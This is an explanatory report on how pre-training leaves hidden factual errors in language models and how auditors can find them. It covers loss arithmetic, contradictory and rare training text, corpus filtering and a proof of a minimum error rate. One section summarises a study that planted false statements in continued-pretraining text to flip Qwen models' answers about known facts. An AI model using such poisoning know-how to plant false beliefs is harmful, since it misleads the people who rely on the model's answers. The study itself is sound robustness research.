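# How pre-training leaves hidden factual errors in language models, and how to find them

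## What a hidden pre-training error is and where it comes from

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. By repeating this step, it can write an essay or answer a question. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models get most of their factual knowledge from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which uses an enormous amount of text from the web, books and encyclopedias. Some of what a model learns from this text is false, and some is learned too weakly or imprecisely to produce a right answer later. These errors stay hidden until someone asks about the affected fact.

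### From text to weights

The network processes text as tokens. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers is split into 27 tokens.

Training changes a model's parameters, a very long list of numbers. Most of them are weights, which the network multiplies its inputs by, and people commonly call the whole list "the weights". Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone may download, on more than 15 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters to hold what was in that text, or one for about every 37 tokens.

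Pre-training is a guessing game with corrections. At each position in the text the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the training program looks up which token really came next, and it then shifts the weights a little so that this token would have been more probable. The quantity that training tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

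or in words, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next. Take the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed in the training text by the two tokens "Charles" and "Darwin". Say the network gives "Charles" a probability of 0.5 and, once "Charles" is in place, gives "Darwin" 0.9. With natural logarithms the two losses are 0.69 and 0.11, and the average is 0.40. The probability of the whole name is the product, 0.45.

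Now suppose a careless web page has "Charles Dickens" in that spot, and the network gives "Dickens" a probability of 0.01. The loss on that token is 4.6, far larger than the loss on the true name, and the correction is larger too. The formula only compares the prediction with the text, whether or not the text is true. OpenAI's plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), points out that statements in the pre-training text aren't labeled true or false.

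This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a series of shorter stages. According to the textbook, they first train it on hundreds of thousands of instructions and questions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses of which people or another model preferred one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as math problems. Post-training changes how a model responds much more than it changes the model's parametric knowledge, which is researchers' term for whatever the model can state from its weights alone, without a web search or a supplied document. A closed-book question is one the model has to answer this way.

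### Why nobody can look a fact up in the weights

An auditor can't read facts such as birthdays directly from a language model's weights, because training doesn't store each sentence in its own place. Training adjusts all the weights on each batch of text, so a sentence about Darwin leaves small changes across numbers that the network also uses for sentences about railways and recipes. The finished network contains a rule that turns any context into probabilities for the next token, and a fact is "in" the network only in the sense that the rule makes the right continuation probable.

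A language model always returns something. The last step of its calculation, a function called softmax, converts the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, and it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero. The program that generates text then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again. Jurafsky and Martin note that plain random drawing can produce any token. If a database has no entry for a person, it returns an empty result, whereas a language model returns a date or whatever else its training has made probable at that point.

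When asked for a date, a language model can also output "I don't know", but those words are just one more possible continuation, competing for probability with all the dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with some 600 billion parameters, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The paper also points out that a system could avoid all such mistakes by combining a fixed table of questions and answers with a calculator and outputting "I don't know" for everything else, but such a system would be useless for nearly everything people want from a language model.

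### Latent errors

A *latent error* is a wrong or unreliable answer that is stored in a model's weights during pre-training and appears only when a prompt elicits it. This report uses *latent error* as a working term because the literature has no settled name for exactly this.

Most papers use the word "hallucination", but its meaning varies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define it as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also count cases in which a model strays from a document that the user supplied or ignores an instruction. If a model garbles a report pasted into the prompt, the error is not latent, because the model had the right information and mishandled it.

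The definition includes "unreliable" because a latent error need not be one particular wrong answer. In Kalai's case, pre-training may well have spread probability thinly over many dates, so the model drew a different one on each attempt. Occasionally it will draw the correct date, about once in 365 attempts if the spread is even, and an auditor who happens to see that attempt will record the fact as known.

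### Four ways to get a birthday wrong

Agnes Tarrow, invented for this example, was a little-known chemist who worked on textile dyes in Leeds and was born on 9 October 1887. If a user asks an assistant for her birthday and gets a wrong date, the error could have arisen in at least four ways.

The first possibility is that the training text was wrong. Suppose a newspaper misprinted the date in Tarrow's obituary as 6 October, and three genealogy sites copied it. The network then correctly learned that 6 October was the most likely continuation. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat it formally. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture by Kalai, explains why a theorist would set these errors aside. They are predictable and therefore less interesting, and assuming clean text makes it possible to show that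 bad text is not the only cause of errors. Their predictability also gives anyone looking for errors a reason to start with them.

The training text may instead have been accurate but barely mentioned Tarrow's birthday. Perhaps the date appeared once, in a parish newsletter, or not at all. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so neither Tarrow's profession nor her home town helps to predict it. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays instead of with "cat" or "dog", which no algorithm, however advanced, could learn to do from the pictures.

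The loss formula shows why a model makes up a date instead of leaving a blank. Suppose a network has no information about the day someone was born, leaving aside the year. In biographies, the words "was born on" come before a date and practically never before an admission of ignorance. If the network spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, its loss on the date is 5.9. If it reserves nine tenths of its probability for some form of "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates, its loss is 8.2. Training on such text therefore pushes the network towards naming a day. Kalai and colleagues argue that removing every error from the text and adding admissions of ignorance would not fix this. They derive a minimum error rate for pre-trained models from the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text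 repeats it many times.

In a third history, the training text was both correct and adequate. Tarrow's date appeared a fair number of times, but the network kept it only roughly, perhaps as an autumn birthday in the 1880s, and it fills in a plausible day such as 19 October. The loss formula rewards this partial knowledge. Narrowing the date from the whole year to the 31 days of October cuts the loss from 5.9 to 3.4. Learning the exact day would remove the remaining 3.4, but only at the few places in trillions of tokens where Tarrow's birthday comes up, and the same weights must also fit other text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that a model of finite size cannot reproduce an unlimited body of facts exactly, so it has to compress them, and the resulting errors fall on facts with no pattern, such as specific dates.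 It follows that a model must get some facts wrong in a large enough world, but the argument does not identify which facts or show how close any existing model is to its limit.

References to books and articles may be a real example. Kalai and colleagues observe that most publications appear in several places (a web page, a curriculum vitae, other people's bibliographies), so rarity should not be much of a problem. Yet invented references have been one of the best-known failures of language models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation inside the network could be the cause, and remark that a plain database of titles, filled from the same training text, would be more reliable.

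In the last case, the model has stored the exact date but fails to recall it when asked a certain question. Given the opening of Tarrow's encyclopedia entry, up to "was born on", it continues with 9 October 1887, but when asked which dye chemist was born on that day, it names somebody else. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and still fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. The paper says that a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one where the fact appeared in training, and *knows* it only if it answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions. A wrong answer about an encoded fact is a recall failure.

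Because a model generates its answer one token at a time, such failures can begin with the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that many closed-book errors come from a wrong first token, and that a model given the right one will often complete the answer correctly. In the earlier example, that token is "Charles". However, the first token also gives away part of the answer, and the researchers do not treat such a correction as proof that the model had encoded the fact.

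### Why the cause matters

Published classifications mostly follow the stages of a model's development. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort causes into data, training and inference (the running of the finished model), and allow the categories to overlap, since a weakness from one stage can cause problems in another. Classifying errors by what happened to the individual fact is more useful to someone investigating a wrong answer, but these categories overlap just as much. If there are only two pages about Tarrow and one has the misprint, false text and rarity both contribute to the error. Rarity and failed recall also often occur together. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models have much more difficulty recalling obscure facts than popular ones, although they encode almost as many of the obscure facts.

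It is hard to tell from a wrong answer what caused it. Any of the four histories could produce the fluent sentence "Agnes Tarrow was born on 19 October 1887", and a test that only scores answers as right or wrong doesn't show which one did. The usual terms don't separate all the cases either. A model that had learned the misprint accurately would fail to reproduce the true date even in a training-like context, so Calderon and colleagues' test would record an encoding failure, as it would for a date that was too rare or that the network stored too coarsely.

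The tests and remedies, however, are quite different.

| What went wrong with Tarrow's date | What would show it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The training text had a false date | Finding the passages about her and comparing them with a birth record | Correcting or removing those passages before training |
| The text gave the date once or never | Counting the passages that state it | Adding text that states it; web search; an answer of "I don't know" |
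| The network stored the date too coarsely | Checking whether a larger network, trained on the same text, gets it right | More weights; a database outside the model |
| The question did not bring the date out | Supplying the original context and seeing whether the date appears | Further post-training; letting the model generate intermediate text before it answers |

A remedy for one cause of error may not fix another, and may even make it worse. For example, a larger network can't learn a birthday that nobody wrote down, and if trained on the misprinted obituary, it would probably reproduce the wrong date, 6 October, more consistently.

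## Checking the training text for false and contradictory statements

The false date in Agnes Tarrow's obituary is in the training text, so an investigator can find it without running a model. Developers can fix such falsehoods before training starts, although Kalai and colleagues showed that clean text would not prevent every error.

Text can be bad in several ways, with different effects on a model. Scattered mistakes are one-off slips, such as a mistyped digit, and they rarely agree with each other. A consistent falsehood, or coherent error, follows a rule across many documents, such as a wrong date copied from site to site or a useless remedy that thousands of pages recommend for the same illness. Outdated statements were true when written. Extraction damage occurs when software converting a scan or web page to plain text joins words that don't belong together. Some text, such as a page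 of hexadecimal codes, makes no claims that could be true or false.

### A phrase from a bad scan

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real laboratory technique. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers scientific misconduct, reported that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper in 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that reads straight across both columns produces the phrase.

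In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to the column fault in two scanned papers from the 1950s and to a separate source, Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The error in the Iranian papers was probably a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. To find out when language models learned the phrase, the researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 did consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024.

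The three researchers thought the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They inferred this from what they knew of each model's training data, since OpenAI does not publish its data. The snippets were also the context most likely to produce the phrase, so the test doesn't show how often a chemist asking about microscopes would see it.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" began as a scanning error, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that repeated it. Elsevier, which had published one of them, at first defended the phrase. It told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor accepted it as a short way of writing "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction. Deleting every page that contains the phrase from the training text would be simple, but Snoswell and colleagues point out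 that this would also delete the pages that explain the mistake, including their own. Deletion also works only for phrases that somebody has already noticed.

### What training does with contradictory text

Suppose the words "Agnes Tarrow was born on" occur four times in the training text, three times before 6 October and once before 9 October. If the network gives 6 October a probability of p and 9 October the rest, its average loss on the date is

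loss = −0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.75/p = 0.25/(1 − p), so the loss is smallest when the network gives the misprint a probability of p = 0.75. Training therefore pushes the network's probabilities towards the proportions in the text. A program that always picks the most probable continuation will then print the misprint every time, and one that samples from the network's probabilities will print the true date on a quarter of attempts. The same applies to outdated facts. When a minister leaves after ten years in office, the text has ten years of pages naming that person as minister and none yet naming the successor.

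In real documents, though, the wording around the date differs from page to page, and a network can learn to continue a genealogy page with one date and a parish register with the other. One answer may also fit better with the rest of the text, which could make the model's probabilities differ from the raw counts. Models trained on contradictory text do tend to favour the correct answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, set out to measure how strong this tendency is.

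### Random errors against consistent ones

Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version of the corpus, while in the other they applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

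Researchers usually score such a model by pairwise comparison, recording whether it gives a higher probability to the correct solution or to one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased whenever an error can take several forms. For example, suppose the problem is 7 × 8 and the program generating the errors could have written 54, 55, 57, 58 or 63. A network that has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and can't predict which wrong answer will appear, gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct 56 and 0.1 to each of the five others. Because the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one, the network scores 100% on problems of this kind, even though it has only reproduced the even split between correct and wrong solutions in its training text.

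Krestnikov's alternative adds up the whole wrong side:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. A network that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50% no matter how many forms the error can take, so a score above 50% is a real advantage for the correct answer. The actual problems had 12 possible wrong solutions on average.

| Parameters | Share of correct answer, random errors | Pairwise score, random errors | Share of correct answer, consistent false rule |
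|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions held 59.0% of the probability against random errors, and 59.4% on a separately built corpus. Both are about nine points above an even split, whereas the pairwise score would lead one to expect 37. The low figures for the smaller networks don't mean that they favoured errors, because small networks assign some of their probability to strings that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no false rule, the correct answer's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

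The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size. Its share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings get more probability. Among problems with solutions of equal length, its share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. A network that predicts text well is in effect a compact description of that text. One false rule takes about as much space to store as the true rule, but random errors have to be memorised one problem at a time, so training should discard them. If this were right, a false system should do worse against the true one the longer its description is. Krestnikov built two experiments to test this prediction, and neither supported it.

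One experiment raised the number of false rules per problem type from one to ten. In the smallest network, the pairwise score for the correct answer rose from 47.0% to 90.1%, as the theory predicts, but its share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The other experiment kept a single false rule but made it longer by adding an offset to a product, with the offset taken from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong string in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% against every string the table could have produced. In both experiments, the apparent gain came from the network's inability to predict which wrong answer would appear. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the idea that prompted the work. The one-entry table is also a single consistent rule, yet the correct answer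 stayed above 50% against it, so consistency alone doesn't determine the outcome, and nobody has worked out what else does.

The share did fall when the network could predict the error. In a further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed the method of picking one for the corpus. When the pick was random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When the pick depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the network could learn, the share dropped to between 43.1% and 44.7%. The correct answer still beat the particular wrong answer in the corpus (by about 65 to 35 in the model Krestnikov used for most of these tests). The drop may also partly reflect less certain arithmetic.

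Frequency can easily outweigh a nine-point advantage. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the models rated the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, that rose to 90%. Pairwise scoring is fair here because the false rule gives only one wrong answer to each problem.

These are small models trained on synthetic mathematics, where a rule connects all the correct answers. No rule connects Tarrow's birthday to anyone else's, so there is even less reason to expect training to favour the true date. Krestnikov also tested ordinary text by replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", the models favoured the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, no better than chance. For random replacements, this percentage is of little use, because one name has about 2,800 possible substitutes and even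 a model trained on clean text put only 5.6% of the probability on the correct name.

### Adding false statements to a trained model

Developers often update a model by continuing its pre-training on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how much false text it takes at this stage to displace a fact the model has already learned. They chose 52 well-established facts, gave each a plausible false alternative (for example, that the fastest animal is the tiger, not the cheetah), and wrote both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts and academic papers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on this text, varying the proportion of false statements.

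When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rate rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives the 55% figure for the whole range from half upwards, but the detailed results show it at 90% or more. The proportion of unclear answers stayed mostly between 25% and 35%, so the false answers replaced correct ones and the models did not become more hesitant. An auditor who looks for signs of uncertainty would miss these errors.

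A model's answers also changed abruptly, staying the same over a long stretch of training and then flipping within a few checkpoints, so a test shortly before the flip would have found little wrong. Answers about concrete, common facts changed more than answers about specialised ones. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but unclear answers replaced them more often than the planted falsehood did.

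The training text in this experiment contained only statements about the chosen facts, so "10%" means a tenth of the statements about a given fact, not a tenth of the web. It would take an enormous campaign to make that proportion of the statements about Paris false, while errors by three genealogists are enough to exceed it for Tarrow.

### Meaningless tokens

Random characters cause a different, much more visible kind of damage. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into clean text and trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on it, with 20 runs per setting. They counted how often the loss diverged, meaning it rose well above its earlier minimum and stayed there. The loss never diverged in the runs on clean text.

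No training run of a 540-million-parameter model diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, but every run diverged at 70%. Noise drawn from only five different tokens was worse than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, and inserting noise between real tokens was worse than replacing real tokens with it. Depth affected divergence more than width did, and a model with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs with 5% noise.

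A training run can fail because of noisy data or, more familiarly, because the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) is too high. An engineer can tell the two apart by the largest attention logit, a raw score that governs how much one token draws on another. A thousand steps into training, noisy runs were at risk of diverging once this score passed about 1,800, and their scores never reached 4,000, the level above which runs with too high a learning rate were at risk. Normalising the vectors that produce these scores, a technique known as QK-layernorm, stopped every divergence. Cleaning the data was still better, because even the noisy runs that stayed stable ended with a higher loss on the clean tokens.

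Recognisable junk text does little harm to a large enough model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added random strings to web text in some training runs and documents with shuffled words in others. Small models performed worse, but the gap closed as models grew, and a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of the shuffled sets than without them. They expect real harm from text that looks normal but is false, for example if a corpus contains enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen". An audit for hidden errors should therefore focus on plausible sentences.

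### Searching for false statements

An auditor needs access to the training text, which most outsiders lack because developers of commercial models seldom release it. Auditors who have access still have to deal with its size. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes building a training corpus from twelve years of Common Crawl, a total of 184.9 billion documents, or 41.4 billion after removing exact copies. If Tarrow's wrong birthday appears in four of the remaining documents, a random sample of a million has about a one in ten thousand chance of including any of them. Random sampling can therefore measure how common errors are, but it will almost never find a particular one.

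To find a particular error, the auditor has to start with the fact in question and search the training text for it. Mohri and colleagues did this on a small scale with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords and had a language model, GPT5-mini, judge whether each one supported the correct answer, refuted it or did neither. An average of 2.03 documents supported the answer and 0.14 refuted it in astronomy, compared with 2.80 and 0.23 in medical genetics and 5.89 and zero in world religions. These results are reassuring about textbook knowledge, but they are little evidence of how accurate the text is about obscure people, for whom there is no answer key and perhaps only one page.

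Without an answer key, the auditor can still look for statements that can't both be true. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CLAIRE that does this. A language model splits a passage into short, self-contained facts. For each fact, CLAIRE searches the rest of Wikipedia, reads what it finds and searches again. As it does so, it looks up unfamiliar terms and checks whether two people merely share a name. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely a contradiction is, and a person checks the high-scoring facts against the passages.

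In one of the contradictions, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A fact-checker who stopped at the first supporting passage would have missed the table.

Out of 700 facts drawn at random from English Wikipedia, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as contradicting something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%, and it is a minimum because CLAIRE misses some. In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, more than half were discrepancies in numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year. These are just the kind of slip that a reader's eye passes over. History articles had the highest rate and mathematics one of the lower ones. (The published rates for single subjects all exceed the overall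 3.3%, so only their order is safe to use.)

People still need to check CLAIRE's results. On a test set of 478 facts, its scores ranked a contradicted fact above an uncontradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines and chatbots.

A contradiction doesn't show which statement is wrong, so someone must still check the original record. Sometimes both statements were true when written but one is now out of date, and the checker has to compare the pages' dates to tell which. A more serious problem is that this method misses any falsehood that nothing in the corpus contradicts. If the parish newsletter was never put online, the obituary and the three genealogy sites all agree about Tarrow, and only a birth record from outside the corpus would show that they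 are wrong.

### What quality filters and source weights do

Most developers rely on automatic filters to screen billions of pages. Rule-based filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. To build a learned filter, a developer trains a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from the general mass of pages, scores every page with it and keeps the top fraction (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025). The good set is typically Wikipedia, according to *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024), an audit of the encyclopedia's data quality.

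Such a score measures how much a page resembles an encyclopedia article, so a well-written page with a wrong date can still score highly. Li and colleagues examined the pages their own learned filter rejected and found that the main reasons were garbled text, broken sentences and other faults of form, rather than factual errors. Filters of this kind can catch severe extraction damage, but they would miss "vegetative electron microscopy" because the sentence around it is grammatical.

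Source weighting changes how often each document appears in training without deleting any. In the Tarrow example, there are three false pages and one true one, the parish newsletter. If the developer includes the newsletter six times, the true date appears six times and the false one three times, and the probability that the best predictor gives the true date rises from 25% to 67%. Krestnikov's frequency results suggest that this should work even against a consistent falsehood. But the developer has to know which source deserves more weight, and can't tell this from the usual scores. Li and colleagues gave more weight to pages that a model had rated highly for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, and to pages on subjects that fewer pages covered. Under this kind of weighting, an error in a good encyclopedia would gain weight along with the text around it.

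### Whether cleaning also removes true facts

The same filters that miss false statements can delete true ones. Li and colleagues ran a conventional set of rules over 39.1 billion web documents, and the rules kept 32.6% of them. After the team dropped five rules, loosened three and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage, 87.3% were kept. A rule that at least 80% of a page must consist of letters had been throwing out formulas, and another removed every page of 50 words or fewer, a limit that would easily exclude a parish notice of a birth. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), common filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in that project's web pages on science, code and mathematics.

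Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can also delete documents that aren't duplicates. Semantic deduplication turns each document into a list of numbers and deletes documents whose numbers are nearly the same. Li and colleagues checked such matches with GPT-4o and found that 37.5% of those in the highest band of similarity were not duplicates. Requiring several matches before deleting a document reduced this to 28%.

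They also describe large families of pages that share a template and differ only in their values, such as tax rates for different jurisdictions, and they count these pages as redundant. That makes sense for teaching a model to write, and their benchmark scores fell when they skipped deduplication. But for factual knowledge, only the value on each page matters, and it may appear nowhere else. A genealogy site with one page per person has the same structure. Deduplication would probably not remove Tarrow's misprint, because the three sites copied only the date and wrote their own text around it.

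More deduplication isn't always better, even by the usual measures. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compared two versions of the same web crawl to design filters for FineWeb, a public training corpus. It used the globally deduplicated version as the example of low quality and the version deduplicated only within that crawl as the example of high quality.

One response is to filter less. Mohri and colleagues compared a sample of raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the tokens. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version. For the full archive, they estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text only after about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs, so filtering still helps for now. They measured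 average loss on other text, which can improve while individual facts disappear.

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) also gives evidence for removing more. The researchers pruned a Wikipedia corpus so that it contained fewer facts and repeated them more evenly. A model with 110 million parameters then memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did from the full text, matching a model ten times its size. When a model is too small for its corpus, deleting some facts makes room for others. The number of correct answers will rise, but the model will invent answers when users ask about the deleted facts.

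An auditor can test whether a cleaning process loses obscure facts more often than well-known ones. The auditor collects obscure facts verified against outside records, along with the raw pages that state them, then runs those pages through the filters and deduplication and counts how many pages per fact survive each stage. The auditor then does the same for well-known facts and for known falsehoods. If a filter keeps a random 32.6% of pages, a fact stated on only one page has a 32.6% chance of surviving, while a fact stated on ten separate pages has a 98% chance of surviving on at least one of them.

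## Estimating which facts are too rare to be learned

Even if every page about Agnes Tarrow were correct, her birthday might appear on only one of them, the parish newsletter, or on none. Most facts are about as obscure. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the information on the web as roughly following a power law, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Researchers call the rare ones the long tail. It has no agreed boundary, and it includes rare diseases, local statutes and much of what people write in languages with few web pages.

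Language models learn rare facts less well because the less often a fact appears in the training data, the less training moves the weights towards it overall. Training on other text between appearances can also undo that movement.

### Counting a fact's appearances

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often a fact appears in training text by counting the documents that mention both of the things the fact connects. For the question of which city Dante was born in, it counts the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count includes pages that a search for one exact sentence would miss because they word the fact differently. The method uses entity linking, in which a program finds mentions of people, places and things and gives each a standard identifier, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as one person.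 Processing 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

A document can mention both names without stating the fact. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 trivia questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% had something relevant. So a count of ten represents perhaps three or four documents that state the fact. Counting only one of the names works much worse, because thousands of documents can mention Florence without stating that an obscure painter was born there. Among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, the count for either name alone did not correlate with accuracy.

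Accuracy rose with the paired counts. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents matched and over 55% when 10,000 did. People who could read the supporting text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. Retraining a 4.8-billion-parameter model without the matching documents for a sample of questions sharply reduced its accuracy on those that had had many documents. Accuracy barely changed on those that had had few, since the original model was already poor at them.

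Using a different web collection would not have helped much. Across five corpora, the counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others.

Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero, because a zero usually meant that the linking program had failed. For a little-known chemist like Tarrow, a zero could equally mean that the fact is missing, so an auditor couldn't discard it. The program also can't count anyone who has no entry in the Wikipedia-based databases it takes identifiers from. The auditor would have to search for spellings of Tarrow's name and read the results, which is feasible when there are only a few.

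Newer models still do badly on rare facts. PopQA, a test that Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, has many questions about rarely mentioned people, places and works. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested the base versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on PopQA. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters answered 13%, 16% and 19% of the questions correctly. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare facts from memory. They extrapolated this from models thousands of times smaller, but Qwen3's small gains from size are consistent with their estimate.

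To see how many appearances are enough for a model to learn a fact, researchers can invent facts and control how often they appear in the training text. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 and statements about fictional capitals in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Over 15 passes through the text, the pre-trained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. The researchers then added differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise to each update to the model. At the stronger noise settings, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.

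Google trained a model, VaultGemma, with this kind of noise. When Ramesh and colleagues had it write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, an average of 39.5% of its claims agreed with the real article, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a similar model trained without noise. GPT-2 XL, which predates all of those articles, scored 39.1%. VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles, but the noise left it about as inaccurate on their topics as a model that had never seen them. It still wrote full articles, and they contained many false claims.

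### Why generating true statements is as hard as recognising them

All these counts describe particular models, but Kalai and colleagues proved a minimum error rate that applies to any network design. They did this by turning a language model into a fact-checker.

Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that the training text contains only valid ones. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to statements in E. Now give the model a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, drawn evenly from E. The fact-checker accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The proof shows that

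err ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudgement rate is the share of test items the fact-checker gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a fact-checker can make, one of which is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the fact-checker accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. The total probability that the model generates one of the accepted errors is therefore at least twice their combined share of the test.

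The fact-checker may also reject valid statements. If these make up a share r of the training text, they make up r/2 of the test, so they contribute r to twice the misjudgement rate. The model gives rejected statements a total probability of at least r − δ, because that total can differ from their share of the training text by at most δ. Valid statements receive very little of it, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

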